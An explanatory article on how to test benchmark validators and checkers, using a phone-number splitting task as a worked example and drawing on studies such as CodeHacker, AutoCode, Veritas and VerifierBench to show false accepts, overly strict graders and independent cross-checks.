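Changing one line of a valid proof is not always a sound way to test whether a checker rejects false proofs. Kirsch found that it fails for the question about squares, because the contradiction follows almost at once from the last few binary digits. Suppose a formula states that a is true, that b is true whenever a is, and that b is false. A proof checker that works through these statements will reach the contradiction whatever the submitted proof contains. It may therefore correctly accept a damaged proof, and a tester who expected a rejection would look for a bug that doesn't exist.

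The false proof that exposed the bug was about a formula that can be satisfied, such as "a or b". Any proof that such a formula cannot be satisfied is invalid, so it is always an error for a checker to accept one.

A designer should confirm that each supposedly wrong solution really is wrong before using it to judge a checker. To audit the official tests of 33 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, *Veritas* cut the reference scripts short or corrupted their output files. The tests accepted 44 of the 133 altered versions, but 34 of those still met every requirement of the task. In some of these, the cut had removed only a line that printed a message. The other ten were false accepts. If the 89 rejected versions were all wrong, the tests accepted 10 of 99 wrong versions, or about 10 percent. Treating every altered version as wrong would have put the rate at 33 percent.

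### A small set of tests for one task

A validator should be tested on illegal inputs and a checker on wrong outputs, to confirm that each rejects them. Both should also be tested on correct but unusual items, which they should accept. A Codeforces problem from a case study in *CodeHacker* is simple enough to illustrate all of these tests. A program receives a length n between 2 and 100 and a phone number of n digits. It must split the number into groups of two or three digits separated by hyphens. For 12345, both 12-345 and 123-45 are correct.

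These six inputs test the validator:

| Input | Required verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| n = 2, number 00 | Accept | Shortest length, only zeros |
| n = 100, with 100 digits | Accept | Longest length |
| n = 1, number 7 | Refuse | Too short |
| n = 101, with 101 digits | Refuse | Too long |
| n = 5, number 1234 | Refuse | A digit is missing |
| n = 5, number 12a45 | Refuse | Contains a letter |

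The next nine outputs test the checker on the number 12345, with 12-345 as the stored answer:

| Output | Required verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 12-345 | Accept | Same as the stored answer |
| 123-45 | Accept | Another valid split |
| 12345 | Refuse | The group is too long |
| 1-23-45 | Refuse | The first group is too short |
| 12-354 | Refuse | Two digits have changed places |
| 12-34 | Refuse | The last digit is missing |
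| 12-345- | Refuse | Ends with a hyphen |
| 12 -345 | Refuse | Contains a space |
| Nothing | Refuse | No answer |

In the last two items of the set, the checker must accept a correct answer. For the number 00712, it must accept 00-712, which a checker that converts each group to a number might reject because it turns 00 into 0. For the number 12, it must accept 12, which has no hyphen.

Apart from the empty output, each wrong output breaks only one rule, so a wrong verdict shows which rule the checker fails to enforce. The CodeContests+ checker for this problem would give two wrong verdicts. It deletes all spaces before examining the output, so it accepts "12 -345". It also accepts "12-345-", because the C++ function it uses to split the text doesn't return an empty piece after a final hyphen.

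### A validator's mistakes have the opposite effect

A checker that is too strict rejects correct solutions, and one that is too lenient accepts wrong ones. Two more of *CodeHacker*'s cases show the opposite effect for validators, where one that is too strict lets wrong solutions pass and one that is too lenient causes correct solutions to fail.

One problem about computer memory uses blocks of size 2ᵇ, where b can be any whole number from 0 to 29. The validator required b to be at least 1, so the test suite could not include a block of size 1, and a program that mishandled such blocks could pass.

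The second problem concerns a social network of up to 2,000 people with at most 100,000 pairs of friends. The validator did not enforce the limit on pairs and allowed all 1,999,000 possible pairs. A correct program that is fast enough for 100,000 pairs may run out of time on twenty times as many, so the validator could cause false rejects.

Each mistake concerns the limit on a single number. An input with b = 0 would have caught the first, and one with 100,001 pairs would have caught the second. Designers can write such tests from the task statement without reading the validator's code.

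### Choosing between machine-written candidates

Writing these tests by hand is slow when a benchmark has thousands of problems. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2025) uses a language model to write them instead. For each problem, the model writes 10 legal inputs and 30 illegal ones that a small change would make legal. It then writes three validators, and the system keeps the one that classifies the most inputs correctly.

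The procedure for checkers is similar. Each of the 40 tests contains a legal input, an output that looks reasonable but may be wrong, the reference solution's output, and the expected verdict. The system again keeps the best of three candidate checkers.

When three quarters of the inputs are illegal, counting correct classifications can give a high score to a validator that rejects legal inputs. A validator that rejects everything scores 30 out of 40. One that rejects all the illegal inputs and four of the legal ones scores 36, while one that accepts every legal input but also accepts five illegal ones scores 35. Whether the validator that scores 36 is the better choice depends on which legal inputs it rejects.

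Zhou and colleagues use a safer rule for interactive tasks, in which the submitted program exchanges messages with a judging program. They rank candidate judges first by whether they accept the reference solution, then by how many slightly altered, faulty copies of it they reject. Validators could be ranked similarly, by first requiring them to accept all legal inputs.

With OpenAI's model o3, the full system's verdicts agreed with the official ones on 91.1 percent of submissions to 7,538 problems, while none of four existing test collections exceeded 81.0 percent. But there is little evidence that the selection step contributed much. In a separate experiment with GPT-5 on 720 recent problems, the full system wrongly rejected 1.2 percent of correct submissions. The rate was 1.3 percent without the selection tests for validators and 1.4 percent without those for checkers. Each figure has an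 uncertainty of about 0.3 points, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

One likely reason is that a strong model's first validator is usually good enough. Another is that three candidates from the same model may share a mistake, which choosing between them can't remove. The model also writes the 40 tests, so they may repeat its misreading of a rule. Any failed test is therefore a good reason to look at the problem, even when the candidate has the highest score of the three.

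### Attacking from both sides

*CodeHacker* repairs a faulty program instead of choosing between several. It looks for errors in its own validator and checker before it searches for inputs that break submissions. In each round, a language model writes one item that the program should reject but might accept, and another that it should accept but might reject. For the phone-number checker, these could be 12-345- and 123-45.

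If the program gets either item wrong, the model receives the failed example and writes a new version. The process ends when the model finds no fault for a set number of rounds in a row.

The greatest danger is a wrong example. If the model mistakenly believes that 1-234 is a valid split, it will "repair" a good checker so that it accepts groups of one digit. *CodeHacker* uses three safeguards against this when it updates checkers:

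- It restricts the examples to small inputs whose right answers are easy to work out.
- The model must derive the supposedly correct output step by step.
- A second language model compares the input, the reasoning and the output with the problem statement, and the system changes the checker only if this model agrees.

These safeguards are reasonable but leave some gaps. Small inputs can't reveal that a checker overflows on large numbers, and the second model may misread an unclear statement in the same way as the first. Rewriting a checker can also undo an earlier fix, so a designer should rerun every previous example on each new version.

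Human experts wrote or corrected the validator or checker when checking was a hard problem, such as deciding whether two graphs have the same structure. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of cases. People also reviewed every program the process changed.

Repairing the checkers reduced both kinds of error. On 1,000 problems with purpose-built checkers, the true negative rate (the share of wrong solutions rejected) rose from 82.08 to 84.04 percent, and the true positive rate (the share of correct solutions accepted) rose from 95.50 to 96.62 percent. The later search for counterexamples raised the true negative rate by much more, 12 points, but new inputs could not have made the old checkers accept the correct solutions they had rejected.

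### A grader that failed half its tests

A checker can do badly on constructed tests without ever having given a wrong score. In *Scientific Agents*, Kassis (2026) wrote rules to grade 60 problems from BioMysteryBench, in which an AI agent analyses biological data and gives a short answer. When Kassis tested the rules on 32 constructed answers that they should have rejected, they rejected only 16.

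Many of the wrong answers contained the right word. If the correct answer is Ebola, a rule that searches for the name will accept "not Ebola" and "Ebola or Marburg". Kassis tried three stricter rules, which rejected answers that contained negative words, offered alternatives, or ran to more than 15 words. Together, they rejected 31 of the 32 wrong answers. They also accepted 16 of 17 constructed correct answers, the same number as the original rules. Every version rejected the remaining one, a numerical answer, because the checker read only the first number in the text. In "of 12 samples, 3 were infected", for example, it would read 12 instead of 3.

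When Kassis regraded the agents' real answers with the stricter rules, no score changed. Stricter rules can only take credit away, so only the 223 answers that the grader had accepted over seven runs could have been affected. None of them relied on the weaknesses that the constructed answers had exposed.

This is good evidence that the weaknesses did not inflate these scores. It is much weaker evidence about other models. All 223 answers came from one model working on the same 60 problems, and a model that hedges more could gain from the original rules. The result also does not mean that the grader accepts half of all wrong answers, because Kassis designed the 32 examples to be difficult.

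Kassis used the stricter rules only to check the results and kept the original rules for the main scores. One argument for this choice is that a rule against negative words would reject "Ebola, not Marburg", which is correct. A designer who adopted that rule would have to ask for only the name.

Another set of tests did change some scores. Kassis wrote 313 tests based on the answer keys of the 60 problems, and they exposed two bugs. One rule checked for sample names in a format that an earlier step had already changed, so it rejected correct answers. Another accepted LINE-2 when the answer was LINE. Fixing the first bug added credit for four answers. In a separate climate science benchmark, some stored answers ended in a comma, so the grader rejected "evaporation" when the key was "evaporation,". Fixing this added credit for 32 responses.

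The difficult constructed answers exposed weaknesses in the checker that did not affect these scores, but a stray comma did affect them. A benchmark needs to test its checker with its real answer keys as well as with constructed wrong answers.

### Wrong verdicts, unreadable inputs and time-outs

An error rate doesn't show what is wrong with a checker. *VerifierBench* compares checkers written by three models on identical submissions:

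| Task | Model that wrote the checker | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update a user's profile | GPT-5.6-sol | 0 of 6 | 18 of 18 | 0 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 18 | 0 |
| | Kimi K3 | 6 of 6 | 16 of 18 | 0 |
| Change an order's address | GPT-5.6-sol | 0 of 9 | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 of 9 | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| | Kimi K3 | 9 of 9 | 8 of 8 | 0 |

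The checkers written by GPT-5.6-sol rejected every wrong solution on both tasks, but only because they rejected every solution. On the first task, the checker tried to read the profile as structured data and rejected it when that failed. On the second, the checker failed on a customer number supplied as plain text, before it had examined the order. Fixing both problems requires correcting the code that reads the input.

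Claude Opus 4.8's checker for the first task read the profile correctly but accepted 12 of the 18 wrong solutions. It confirmed that the location had changed without properly checking that the name and email address had stayed the same, so it needs another condition to cover those fields.

Kimi K3's checker for a third task, a repair to the Django web framework, judged nine of 15 submissions correctly and timed out on the other six, five of which were wrong. Counting the time-outs as rejections would have made the checker look right on 14 of the 15, even though it reached no verdict on five of those. The time-outs show that the checker needs to be faster or have a longer time limit, but they don't show whether its rules are correct.

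*VerifierBench* records missing verdicts separately, so time-outs and most crashes aren't counted as rejections. But if a checker catches its own error and prints "fail", the error looks like a rejection. A checker should therefore report such errors as "not judged". Running it several times on the same submissions can also reveal inconsistent verdicts. In an audit of 500 tasks from the benchmark MCP-Atlas, *Veritas* found 72 on which the official judge, a language model, changed its verdict on identical input.

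### How strict a comparison should be

*Veritas* has a rule that each comparison in a checker should be as loose as possible while still separating correct solutions from wrong ones. For example, if a program must refuse a negative price, the checker can test for the right type of error without requiring a particular message. This avoids turning a detail of the reference solution into a requirement.

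The rule is one of nine principles that *Veritas* gives the language model that writes its checkers. On 58 customer-service tasks, the checkers' agreement with the official verdicts was 0.787 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Without the nine principles, agreement fell to 0.250 because the model added conditions that rejected correct solutions. On software repairs, removing the principles lowered agreement by only 0.032. The experiment removed all nine at once, so it doesn't show how much this rule contributes.

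Even with the principles, the checkers were often too strict. On Terminal-Bench, they accepted only 45 percent of the reference solutions. Official checkers were more often too lenient. On 36 of 106 DeepSWE tasks, for example, they gave full marks to the reference patch with one part missing.

The rule also depends on having good examples of wrong solutions. Suppose a designer's only wrong outputs for the phone-number task have changed or missing digits. The loosest comparison that rejects them would remove the hyphens and check that the digits match. It would classify all the known examples correctly but also accept 12345, which hasn't been split at all. Before loosening a comparison, a designer should collect at least one wrong output for each requirement that violates that requirement.

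### Testing the tests

The tests used on a checker may be too weak, so *VerifierBench* screens its tests with three dummy checkers: one accepts everything, one rejects everything, and one accepts only the reference solution. Each dummy must fail at least one test. The phone-number set passes this screening because the third dummy fails on 123-45 and the other two are easy to catch.

*VerifierBench* also applies mutation testing to the official checkers, by removing a condition or making it always succeed. Its tests detected all 1,410 such changes. For example, if someone removed the rule on group length from the phone-number checker, the outputs 12345 and 1-23-45 would reveal the change. But because this method only alters existing conditions, it can't reveal that the checker never checked for a final hyphen, so designers still have to compare the tests with the task statement.

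Tests of a checker are least reliable when the checker's author also writes them. In one *VerifierBench* case, a model's checker for a Django repair refused any patch that changed a file named `__init__.py`, although the task had no such rule. The model tested its checker with a repair to a different file. That test passed, and more tests of the same kind would not have exposed the error. All four correct solutions in the benchmark changed an `__init__.py` file, so the checker rejected them all.

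Kirsch's system had a similar problem. It checked a translation by running the original program and the translated version in separate components and comparing the results step by step. But the component that ran the original and the one that made the translation both misread a multiplication instruction as addition, so the results always agreed. A person found the mistake during a manual review. In another incident, three existing tests required the wrong result that a bug produced, so fixing the bug would have made them fail.

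The same thing can happen in a benchmark when the reference solution, the checker and the submission are all based on a single misunderstanding. The checker then accepts a wrong solution, and comparing the three doesn't reveal the error.

Kirsch measured the problem by planting the same six mistakes, such as treating subtraction as addition, in both components. The step-by-step comparison missed all six, as did a set of questions whose expected answers came from the faulty component. A second translator, derived from a formal description of the processor instead of the written manual, disagreed with the first on four of the six. An independently produced simulator of the processor eventually exposed all six.

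At first, even the simulator failed to catch one of the six, which made the system compare numbers as if they had no sign. Signed and unsigned comparisons agree when both numbers have the same sign, as every pair in the tests did. Comparing −1 with 1 exposes the mistake, because the bits of −1 represent a huge positive number when read as unsigned. Checking against an independent implementation therefore also requires inputs that would reveal such mistakes.

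These experiments cover one system and a handful of planted mistakes, so the exact counts matter less than the pattern. Every method that relied on the shared misreading failed to catch it, and the methods that caught it used a separate source. This suggests that a benchmark should have someone write a second checker from the task statement, without seeing the first checker or the reference solution. OpenFrontiers takes a similar approach by requiring two separately written proof checkers to agree.

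Writing a second checker takes extra work, and two people can still misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. For many tasks, it is less work to write a slow program that tries every possible answer to a small input. Such a program is often so simple that it leaves little room for error. For the phone-number task, it could list all the valid ways to split numbers of up to ten digits, then compare this list with the outputs that the checker accepts. When the two differ, the designer should use the task statement to decide which answer is correct and keep the example as a permanent test.
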